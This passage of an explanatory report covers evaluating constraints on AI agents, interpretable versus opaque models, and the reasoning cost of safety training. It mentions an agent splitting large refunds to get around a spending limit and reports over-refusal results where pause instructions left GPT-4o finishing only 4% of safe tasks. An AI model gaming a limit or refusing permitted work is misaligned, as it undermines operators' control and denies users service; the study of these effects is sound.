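A language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations and their severity, and it may have made mistakes. The way the researchers converted its scores into weights is also debatable. They told the model to rate exposure of personal data as high severity, at 6 to 8 out of 10, but their formula treats scores in that range as medium. A shop using the metric should set the weights based on its own losses.

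### Putting a value on the difference

Reliability scores don't say whether a constraint is worth its cost. For that, the builder needs to put successes, severe failures and oversight in the same units. Suppose a test gives these invented results:

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 80% | 74% |
| Severe failures | 1% | 0.1% |
| Oversight cost per task | 0 | 0.02 |

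Let a success be worth 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a severe failure −L. The average value of a task is then:

without the constraint: 0.80 − 0.01L

with the constraint: 0.74 − 0.001L − 0.02

Per task, the constraint loses 0.06 successes and requires oversight equivalent to another 0.02, but it avoids 0.009 severe failures. It is therefore worth using when L, the loss from a severe failure measured in completed tasks, is greater than 0.08/0.009, or about 8.9. If a completed task is worth $10, a severe failure has to cost more than about $89.

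| Cost of a severe failure | Value per task without the constraint | Value per task with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 8.9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

An agent that drafts internal notes may never do anything whose harm is nine times the benefit of a good note. An agent that can delete customer records could easily do that much harm. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore disagree about the constraint because they have different tasks in mind.

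The oversight cost needs as careful an estimate as the failure rates. At $10 a task, an oversight cost of 0.02 is 20 cents, which pays for 24 seconds of an employee's time at $30 an hour, or a four-minute review of one task in ten. If reviews cost 0.05 per task instead, the break-even cost of a severe failure rises from 8.9 to about 12.2.

The result also depends on how referrals are counted. Suppose that four of the six percentage points of lost success are tasks the agent correctly passed to staff, who completed them, and that the 0.02 already counted covers their work. The real loss of success is then only two percentage points, and the constraint is worthwhile once the loss from a severe failure exceeds about 4.4.

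Some builders will not want to trade severe failures against successes, because one such failure could close the business. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues suggest setting minimum safety results and failing any agent that misses one, however well it does on average.

### Common mistakes

It is easy to make the mistake of testing the agent before adding the controls, because developers often publish results for the model alone. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with read-only access in a sandbox poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. If the shop adds its $50 limit after the test, it won't know how many valid refunds the limit delays or whether the agent has started splitting large refunds into small ones. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool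 changes.

Human approval is also part of the system. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. They also suggest slipping in proposals that contain errors, with the proposed action blocked in advance, to see whether reviewers notice.

Another mistake is to count correct refusals as failures. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research that found graders of web agents gave zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. The paper also cites an example of the opposite error, giving credit for doing nothing, in which an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, ahead of GPT-4o.

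Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian avoid both errors by testing situations in which the agent should stop alongside matched ones in which it should go ahead. In 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent lacked something it needed, such as the user's approval. In 24 safe ones, it had everything. They report the share of each that an agent handled correctly:

| | Hazardous scenarios stopped | Safe scenarios completed |
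|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no added policy | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, written instructions to pause | 83% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, check outside the model | 90% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added policy | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, check outside the model | 88% | 75% |

The written instructions made the GPT-4o agent almost useless, but a test with only hazardous scenarios would have made them look like a success. The outside check made GPT-4o both safer and more useful, but it made Llama somewhat less useful. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and with 24 safe scenarios, each one changes the result by about four percentage points.

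Comparing a constrained model with a different, unconstrained model can make a helpful constraint look harmful. In tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, removing randomness raised OpenCUA's success rate from 22.6% to 25.9%. Comparing that 25.9% with the 32.9% that Qwen achieved without the constraint would wrongly suggest that the constraint lowered success by seven points.

Samples are often too small, especially for rare harms. Running each of the 26 τ-bench tasks five times, for 130 runs per model, leaves a 27% chance of missing a severe failure that occurs independently in 1% of runs. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% rate takes roughly 1,000 runs in each condition. Even then, ten severe failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the net-value example, that range alone would put the break-even cost between about 20 and 4.7.

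Repeating the same tasks can't fully make up for having too few of them. Milletarì and Kundu show why with a formula for the variance of a measured success rate:

variance = (τ² + σ²/N) / M

Here M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs of each. τ² measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and σ² measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Suppose τ² is 0.06 and σ² is 0.10. With 100 tasks run once each, the typical error is 4 percentage points. Running each task five times reduces it to 2.8, but no number of repeats will reduce it below 2.4. Running 400 different tasks once each reduces it to 2. The shop still needs some repeats to measure consistency.

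*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating the smallest difference a test could detect before running it. This calculation can go wrong. According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a common shortcut for paired comparisons gives only half the required sample size, which was about 1,028 in the paper's example.

When thousands of runs are too expensive, a builder can test the situations most likely to cause the failure. Engineers call this accelerated testing, and Pan, Hong and Xie propose it for AI systems. Suppose one refund request in 50 comes from a customer who pressures the agent to break the rules, and the agent gives in half the time. The overall failure rate is then 1%, which is hard to measure with ordinary requests. With 100 difficult requests, the builder could measure the 50% rate easily. To calculate the overall rate from that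 result, the shop must know how often such customers appear, which it can learn only from its own records.

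## Choosing an interpretable or an opaque model

Requiring an interpretable model is harder to test than a spending limit, which a builder can switch on and off, because meeting the requirement usually means building a different model. Researchers call a model opaque, or a black box, if nobody can follow how it reaches its outputs. Many have assumed that opaque models predict better than interpretable ones. If they are right, a lender that wants a model its staff can follow must make more bad loans or turn away more good customers.

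### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

The statistician Leo Breiman gave an influential account of the choice in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Most statisticians, he wrote, assumed a formula for the process that produced the data, such as a straight line with some random noise, and drew conclusions from the fitted formula. A smaller group treated that process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman favoured the second approach and accepted that it often produced models nobody could interpret. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. His own method, the random forest, combines the votes of many trees. He gave it an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

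In 2016 DARPA, a US military research agency, illustrated the same idea with a diagram when it invited proposals for its programme on explainable AI. The diagram plotted predictive performance against explainability, with neural networks near the accurate end and decision trees near the explainable end.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that DARPA's diagram did not come from any data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that anyone could draw a fair version. For example, comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would partly measure 34 years of progress in computing.

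### Rudin's case against opaque models

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of missed payments. She argues that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on well-prepared data of this kind. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these led to significant improvements.

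Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A learning method called CORELS used Florida data to produce a model that fits in one sentence. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that COMPAS and the CORELS model have similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

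This comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and it would probably be interpretable if published. The credit-scoring company FICO ran a better test in 2018, a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. An interpretable model from a team that included Rudin performed no worse.

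A builder could instead keep the opaque model and add explanations afterwards. Rudin argues that an explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, the builder could use the explanation as the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which ones. It may also match an output but give the wrong reason. For example, a model might use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. An approximation of that model could then attribute a prediction to the person's race even though the model never used race.

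A complex model also gives people more chances to make mistakes when they use it. If staff type 130 items into each form, with a 1% chance of mistyping each item, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Opacity makes it hard for a judge to tell what a score leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

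### Why a simple model may be among the accurate ones

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect good interpretable models. Her argument has four steps.

1. A finite amount of data can't identify a single best model. For example, a model that is right 85% of the time will typically score about one percentage point above or below that on 1,000 test cases, so the test can't reliably separate it from a model that is right 84.5% of the time.
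2. Many models will therefore come close to the best measured accuracy, as Fazelpour also notes. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.
3. If there are enough of them and they differ enough from each other, some can probably be approximated by simple functions.
4. Those simple functions are both accurate and interpretable.

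The third step is the most doubtful. Rudin says only that a large and varied set "probably" contains such functions. If the true pattern is complicated, every accurate model may be complicated too. Her evidence is that quite different algorithms often get similar scores, which supports the second step more than the third.

Even if a good simple model exists, the builder has to find it. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

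share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS solved this problem for the Florida data in under a minute, though Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing time and expertise. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model can cost far more.

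### How additive models work

A rule list is easy to read but may be too crude for many problems. Generalised additive models are more flexible. A linear model multiplies each feature, such as age, by a fixed number and adds up the results. An additive model instead learns a curve for each feature:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here b is a starting value, each x is a feature, and each f is the curve for that feature. Risk can therefore stay flat until age 50 and then rise steeply, which a doctor can see on a graph. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

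Suppose a model that predicts a patient's risk of death starts with a score of −3, then adds 0.9 for the patient's age and 0.7 for low blood pressure. The score is now −1.4, which corresponds to a risk of about 20%. If the model also subtracts 0.4 because the patient has asthma, the score falls to −1.8 and the risk to about 14%. The doctor can see exactly how much each fact contributed to the score.

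Several methods can learn the curves. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes one that uses neural networks and another, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), that uses decision trees. An EBM takes one feature at a time and fits a very small tree to the errors that remain. It adds a fraction of that tree's output to the feature's curve, then moves on to the next feature, and repeats the cycle many times. Since each tree uses only one feature, the trees for age add up to a single age curve.

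A model that only adds up the separate effects of each feature can't represent a drug that helps young patients but harms old ones. Builders can add terms for chosen pairs of features and show each term as a coloured map. But Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the maps learned by common methods are often too irregular for an expert to check. His alternative allows only maps with a single smooth peak or dip. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

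### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. They compared models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.77.

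Another system trained on the same data produced readable rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that kept them alive.

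The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that the rules hadn't revealed, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower score.

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They trained an additive model that included pairs of variables on data from about 14,000 patients. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees, both opaque methods. The readable model appears to have closed most or all of the old gap, although the 1990s figures come from a separate experiment.

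The model had learned the asthma pattern too, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. This time the researchers could see the patterns and remove or correct them. In the invented example above, setting the asthma term to zero would raise the patient's predicted risk from 14% back to 20%.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the problem, because patients with asthma did survive more often in the test data, and a model scored better if it called them low-risk. A builder could find the pattern in an opaque model by changing the asthma entry and seeing whether the prediction changes, but she would have to think of asthma first. An additive model shows her every term, although she still needs someone with medical knowledge to recognise which ones are dangerous.

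### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2011) compared opaque and transparent methods on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The opaque methods were generally more accurate, but often only slightly. Both kinds of method have improved since then, so the difference may have changed.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) found that interpretable models performed almost as well as opaque ones. They trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had ever had a heart attack, using 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey. The table gives the AUROC of four of them. CatBoost uses boosted trees, and TabICL is a large neural network that other researchers had already trained to make predictions from tabular data.

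| | All 39 features | Two features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

The researchers removed two features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Both tend to follow from heart trouble, so they would be of little use for finding people whose disease nobody had noticed. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap that remained between the best and worst of the ten models. The EBM made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

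Even logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model, so the survey probably contains few patterns that only a complex model could use. The result may not carry over to data with more of them.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM's readable form to reduce a difference in how well it worked for men and women. With one risk threshold for everyone, the model detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. They edited the terms that involved sex and adjusted the starting values for men and women, which cut the average gap from about 13 percentage points to one. An opaque model with separate thresholds for men and women did about as well, so reducing the gap didn't require an interpretable model. The EBM did show that sex affected its predictions partly through combinations with age, general health and smoking.

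Comparisons across many datasets give more mixed results. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranks models on a collection of regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. The EBM ranked best among the interpretable models and ahead of XGBoost, a popular opaque method, but some other opaque models ranked higher. Average ranks don't show how large the differences were.

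Performance also depends on which interpretable method a builder chooses. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. EBMs and a method that searches for formulas usually led on the 137 regression datasets. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best. A builder who tries only a decision tree may therefore blame interpretability for poor performance that another interpretable model would have avoided. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

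The other axis of DARPA's diagram is also open to question. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured how well people understood models in two public-policy settings, instead of assuming that simple models were easier to understand. People could understand black-box models with added explanations as well as they understood interpretable ones, and extra information about a model sometimes confused them. A builder who accepts lower accuracy for a more readable model should check that its intended readers can use it. That check would not show whether the model improves their decisions.

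### Why images and text are harder

All these results come from tables, where someone has already chosen meaningful columns. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph shows a bird, and the same bird can appear anywhere in the frame. An additive model with a curve for each pixel would therefore be useless, even though people could in principle read it. Text has a similar problem, since "not" can reverse the meaning of a word that comes much later. A network has to learn useful features itself, and nothing in ordinary training makes those features match human ideas.

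Rudin suggests defining interpretability differently for each field. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow by adding up how closely its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Because these comparisons are the calculation, nobody has to reconstruct them later. According to Rudin, these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from, though they are harder to train.

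Errors like the asthma pattern can also go unnoticed in opaque image models. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images. The word indicated the kind of X-ray machine, so the network could do well at one hospital and fail at another that used its machines differently.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

Language models have so far been the hardest models to make interpretable, but some developers have tried to build them that way from the start. A language model calculates with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. An ordinary, or dense, model uses nearly all its weights, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ideas.

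In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest values in each block of weights and set the rest to zero, reducing the number they kept as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

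They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network (called a circuit) that could do it with everything else held at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detected an opening mark, another recorded its type, and a later part of the network copied the type to the end of the text. The researchers also predicted mistakes from a circuit that tracked nested brackets. This circuit averaged over all the preceding text, so they expected long lists to dilute the signal. Long lists did make the model fail, as well as dense models of similar ability.

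Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, which are easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

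A cheaper use of sparse models may be to study dense ones. In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between their internal states. They could then shift the dense model's output in the expected direction by changing a readable feature in the sparse model.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can understand a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which was not true of dense models. Being easier to understand makes sparse models more useful for research but doesn't reduce their cost.

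### Language models that use named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a less drastic constraint. Their company, Guide Labs, labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. It then added a stage near the end of the model that represents the text as a combination of these concepts, some further concepts without names, and a remainder. For each possible next word or word fragment, the model calculates

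score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The sum is exact, so a user can see which concepts raised or lowered the score. The developer can also strengthen or weaken a concept directly. But the calculation is only partly readable. In the version before instruction training, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for about 88% of the scores by size. Nobody supplied a meaning for the unnamed concepts, and the layers that decide which concepts are present are as opaque as in any other model.

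The company's model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion weights. The table compares its average test scores with those of open models of similar size. The last column is the simple average of the other models' scores.

| | Steerling-8B | Range of other models | Average of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 51.6 | 48.2–67.3 | 57.8 |
| After instruction training | 33.6 | 27.9–55.4 | 45.4 |

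Madsen and colleagues emphasise the first comparison, in which Steerling-8B scored roughly 10% below the other models even though their training used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The second comparison uses somewhat different tests and shows a gap of about 26%. Neither shows how much of the gap is due to interpretability, because the models also differed in training data and design.

The researchers trained smaller models with and without the concept stage on the same data. They conclude that the stage lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as the model grows. Their evidence for large models is indirect. The concept stage made up about 89% of the model at ten million weights but only about 4% at eight billion, which probably made the smallest versions unusually weak and the improvement with size look too steep. An eight-billion-weight model without the stage would have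 settled the question, but they don't report one.

A 2026 survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, reports that language models built to be interpretable typically perform worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. Someone who needs a highly capable language model today will probably have to use an opaque one. Developers can train such a model to write out its reasoning in readable form, but the model itself remains opaque.

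### Fitting the readable model first

For decisions based on tabular data, the builder can directly measure how much accuracy, if any, an interpretable model loses compared with an opaque one. A hospital could do this when choosing a model to predict which patients will become seriously ill.

1. *Check the features.* The hospital removes anything it won't know when it has to make the decision. Otherwise it may choose between two models on the basis of an accuracy that neither will have in use.
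2. *Fit several readable models.* These might include a short rule list, a points score and an additive model, since no single method is always best.
3. *Fit a strong opaque model to the same data.* It shows how much accuracy might be available. Both kinds deserve the same care, or the comparison will favour whichever one the builder worked on harder.
4. *Test them on local data from a later period.* A model can lose accuracy when the patients or equipment change. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested their 2022 models on the 2023 survey without retraining or changing the thresholds, and performance changed by no more than 0.002.
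5. *Have clinicians read the best readable model.* They may find a pattern like the asthma one, in which case the builder corrects it and tests the model again.
6. *Turn the remaining gap into decisions.* A difference in AUROC means little to a hospital until it knows how many patients the difference affects.

Suppose 500 patients in the test became seriously ill. With the same number of alarms, the opaque model found 430 and the readable one found 420. The opaque model found 25 patients the readable one missed, and the readable one found 15 the opaque one missed. McNemar's test gives (25 − 15)²/40 = 2.5, which is below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With four times as many patients and the same proportions, the value would be 10 and the difference would probably be real.

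The hospital would then have to decide whether two more missed patients in every hundred are too many. A shop choosing which advertisement to show could ignore that gap, but a hospital may not be able to. But if clinicians found a dangerous pattern in step 5, the readable model may still be the better choice. The test can't count the patients that pattern would have harmed, because they received different care when the hospital collected the data.

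Rudin proposes two rules that would make organisations carry out part of this procedure. The first would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, though she accepts that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from taking part in useful work. The second would only require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, which a builder who had followed the steps above would already know.

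## Training for safety and readable reasoning

A developer can't read most of what happens inside a large language model but can still constrain what it learns to do. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make the model worse at mathematics, programming and other unrelated work.

### How safety training can damage other skills

After pretraining, in which a language model learns from its initial text, developers train it on the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it example requests with good responses and adjust its weights to make those responses more likely. Reinforcement learning instead rewards good responses that the model writes itself. In safety training, many of the requests are harmful, and the good response to those is a refusal.

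The model uses the same weights to refuse a request and to solve an equation, so a change that helps with one can harm the other. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, analyse this by comparing two directions of change. Let s be the direction in which changing the weights improves safety fastest, and r the direction in which it improves reasoning fastest. Each is a list of numbers, one per weight. A small training step of size η in direction s changes reasoning performance by about

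η × (s · r)

where s · r means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose a model had only two weights, with s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 2). Then s · r = 3 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2, so each safety step would make reasoning slightly worse. If s · r were positive, each safety step would make reasoning better. The sign depends on the model and the training examples, so the formula doesn't imply that safety and reasoning must conflict.

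A model can also learn habits from its training examples that the developer didn't intend. If every example contains a few words of reasoning and then a refusal, the model may start to reason briefly about everything, including problems that need long reasoning.

The concern that alignment training makes models less capable is older than today's reasoning models. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, credit Askell and colleagues with the first study of this "alignment tax", in 2021. The next year, OpenAI used human feedback to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The training lowered some benchmark scores, though mixing in pretraining data reduced the loss. But people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion,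 a gain that the benchmark scores alone would not have shown.

### What refusals cost a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers teach them to do this with problems in subjects such as mathematics, and this training can undo earlier safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what a model lost when they tried to restore its safety.

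The researchers started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, and fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. One version used DirectRefusal, a dataset in which a short, fixed piece of reasoning comes before each refusal. Another used SafeChain examples, which have long chains of reasoning. The researchers tested each version on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked 1,000 harmful questions and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful.

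| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model on short refusals removed almost all its harmful answers but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training it instead on refusals that included reasoning kept about two thirds of the reasoning improvement, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as the model it came from.

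Results were broadly similar for two other 32-billion-weight models. Training on short refusals lowered both models' GPQA scores by about 15 percentage points. Training on reasoned refusals lowered the score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by only one point, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. For a model called LIMO, reasoned refusals lowered the GPQA score by eight points, and the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that a model loses less skill when the training examples resemble its own writing.

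The damage from short refusals is far too large and consistent to be luck. The smaller losses are less certain because AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 30% means just three fewer correct answers. All three models also came from the same base model. After the reasoning training had finished, the researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, with no ordinary tasks among the 1,000 examples. They call this a simplified version of how developers produce such models. The experiment shows that this procedure substantially harms reasoning, but other ways of teaching a model to refuse may do much less damage.

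### Methods that reduce the loss

Xie and colleagues tested the conjecture about familiar writing by asking the model to put the reasoning and refusal in each training example into its own words. If a rewording was too long or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. They then fine-tuned the model as usual.

Before safety training, the model s1.1-7B, which has about seven billion weights, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and 38.3% on three safety tests. The table shows its averages after training on three safety datasets.

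| | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, rewording recovered about 30 of the 39 reasoning points lost through plain fine-tuning, but safety fell by three points. The model still lost 9 to 16 reasoning points, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. The model may therefore have already been able to recognise harmful requests, in which case much of the usual training is unnecessary.

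The exact figures probably depend on how the researchers ran the tests. The untrained s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on a test of knowledge in 14 subjects, half the score of an ordinary model of the same size. The tests allowed only 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, so the model may have reached the limit before finishing.

**Removing the part of each step that conflicts.** *SAVeR²*, by Sun and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning on harmful requests and ordinary problems together. Whenever a safety step would harm reasoning, the method replaces s with

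s′ = s − [(s · r) / (r · r)] × r

In the two-weight example, s · r = −2 and r · r = 4, so s′ = (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). The update still moves the weights three units in the direction that doesn't affect reasoning, and it no longer moves them against r. This adjustment protects reasoning only approximately, because the directions change as the weights change and the formula leaves out some effects of larger steps.

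On a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average of five general tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. On a model with 14 billion weights, safety rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and the general average rose slightly. Without the correction, the smaller model did modestly worse, scoring 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH500 and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on a programming test.

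Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the average hides a drop in the smaller model's programming score. That model scored 39.8 on the programming test before safety training and six points lower afterward, even with the correction. The drop would probably be noticeable to a company that wanted the model for programming.

**Teaching safety earlier.** In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning. The model wrote out its reasoning about harmful and ordinary requests in the same format, covering the goal, relevant facts, likely consequences and best response. Another model filtered the results, and the original model then trained on what remained, much as it had trained on text during pretraining.

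A comparison used the same written reasoning at different stages on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| | Attack success | General test average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on other examples | 22.8% | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the new examples | 22.8% | 68.9% |
| New examples in the earlier stage | 7.5% | 74.7% |
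| Earlier stage, then fine-tuning | 5.4% | 74.6% |

The earlier stage also included ordinary tasks, so the higher general scores don't mean that learning to refuse improves mathematics. But the timing mattered, since the same examples did almost nothing when the researchers used them for fine-tuning.

Safety also lasted better through later fine-tuning. The full version of the method had an attack success rate of 5.5% when half the later fine-tuning examples concerned safety, and 7.6% when none did. Without later safety examples, the rates for two other methods that introduce safety data early rose more, from 7.7% to 17.3% and from 7.3% to 14.5%. This stability is useful because organisations often retrain a model for their own work and may include no safety examples. Zhao and colleagues tested models with up to eight billion weights, so the benefit may be different in much larger ones.

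### How much of the tax comes from the recipe

Models that reach the same level of safety can lose very different amounts of reasoning ability, so safety itself doesn't cause the loss. In tests by Xie and colleagues, two models both averaged 98.4% on safety, but they averaged 21.1% and 42.3% on reasoning. The only difference between them was the wording of the training examples.

The results of safety training also depend on the method. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same STAR-1 safety prompts. On a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate in one safety test from 26% to 59% but lowered the GPQA score from 49.2% to 47.5%. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate to 66%, and the GPQA score was 49.7%. On Qwen3-8B, however, reinforcement learning lowered the GPQA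 score by about a point, while supervised fine-tuning did not lower it.

Poorly chosen examples lowered performance much more. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on another safety dataset cut its AIME24 score from 74.2% to 60.1% but raised its refusal rate only from 40% to 43%. Reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts raised the refusal rate to 58% without lowering the AIME24 score.

Jia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning harms reasoning by making a model consider fewer alternatives. They measured how uncertain the DeepSeek model was about what to write after words such as "wait" and "but". On the AIME24 problems, fine-tuning reduced this uncertainty more than reinforcement learning did. But the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on AIME24 than the original, which doesn't fit the explanation well.

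Training for other goals can cause a similar loss. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B on people's preferences for helpful answers lowered its average score on five general tests from 76.9 to 71.5. Training on a random subset of the data lowered the average only to 74.8 and kept most of the improvement in helpfulness. Some of the loss therefore comes from training more than necessary.

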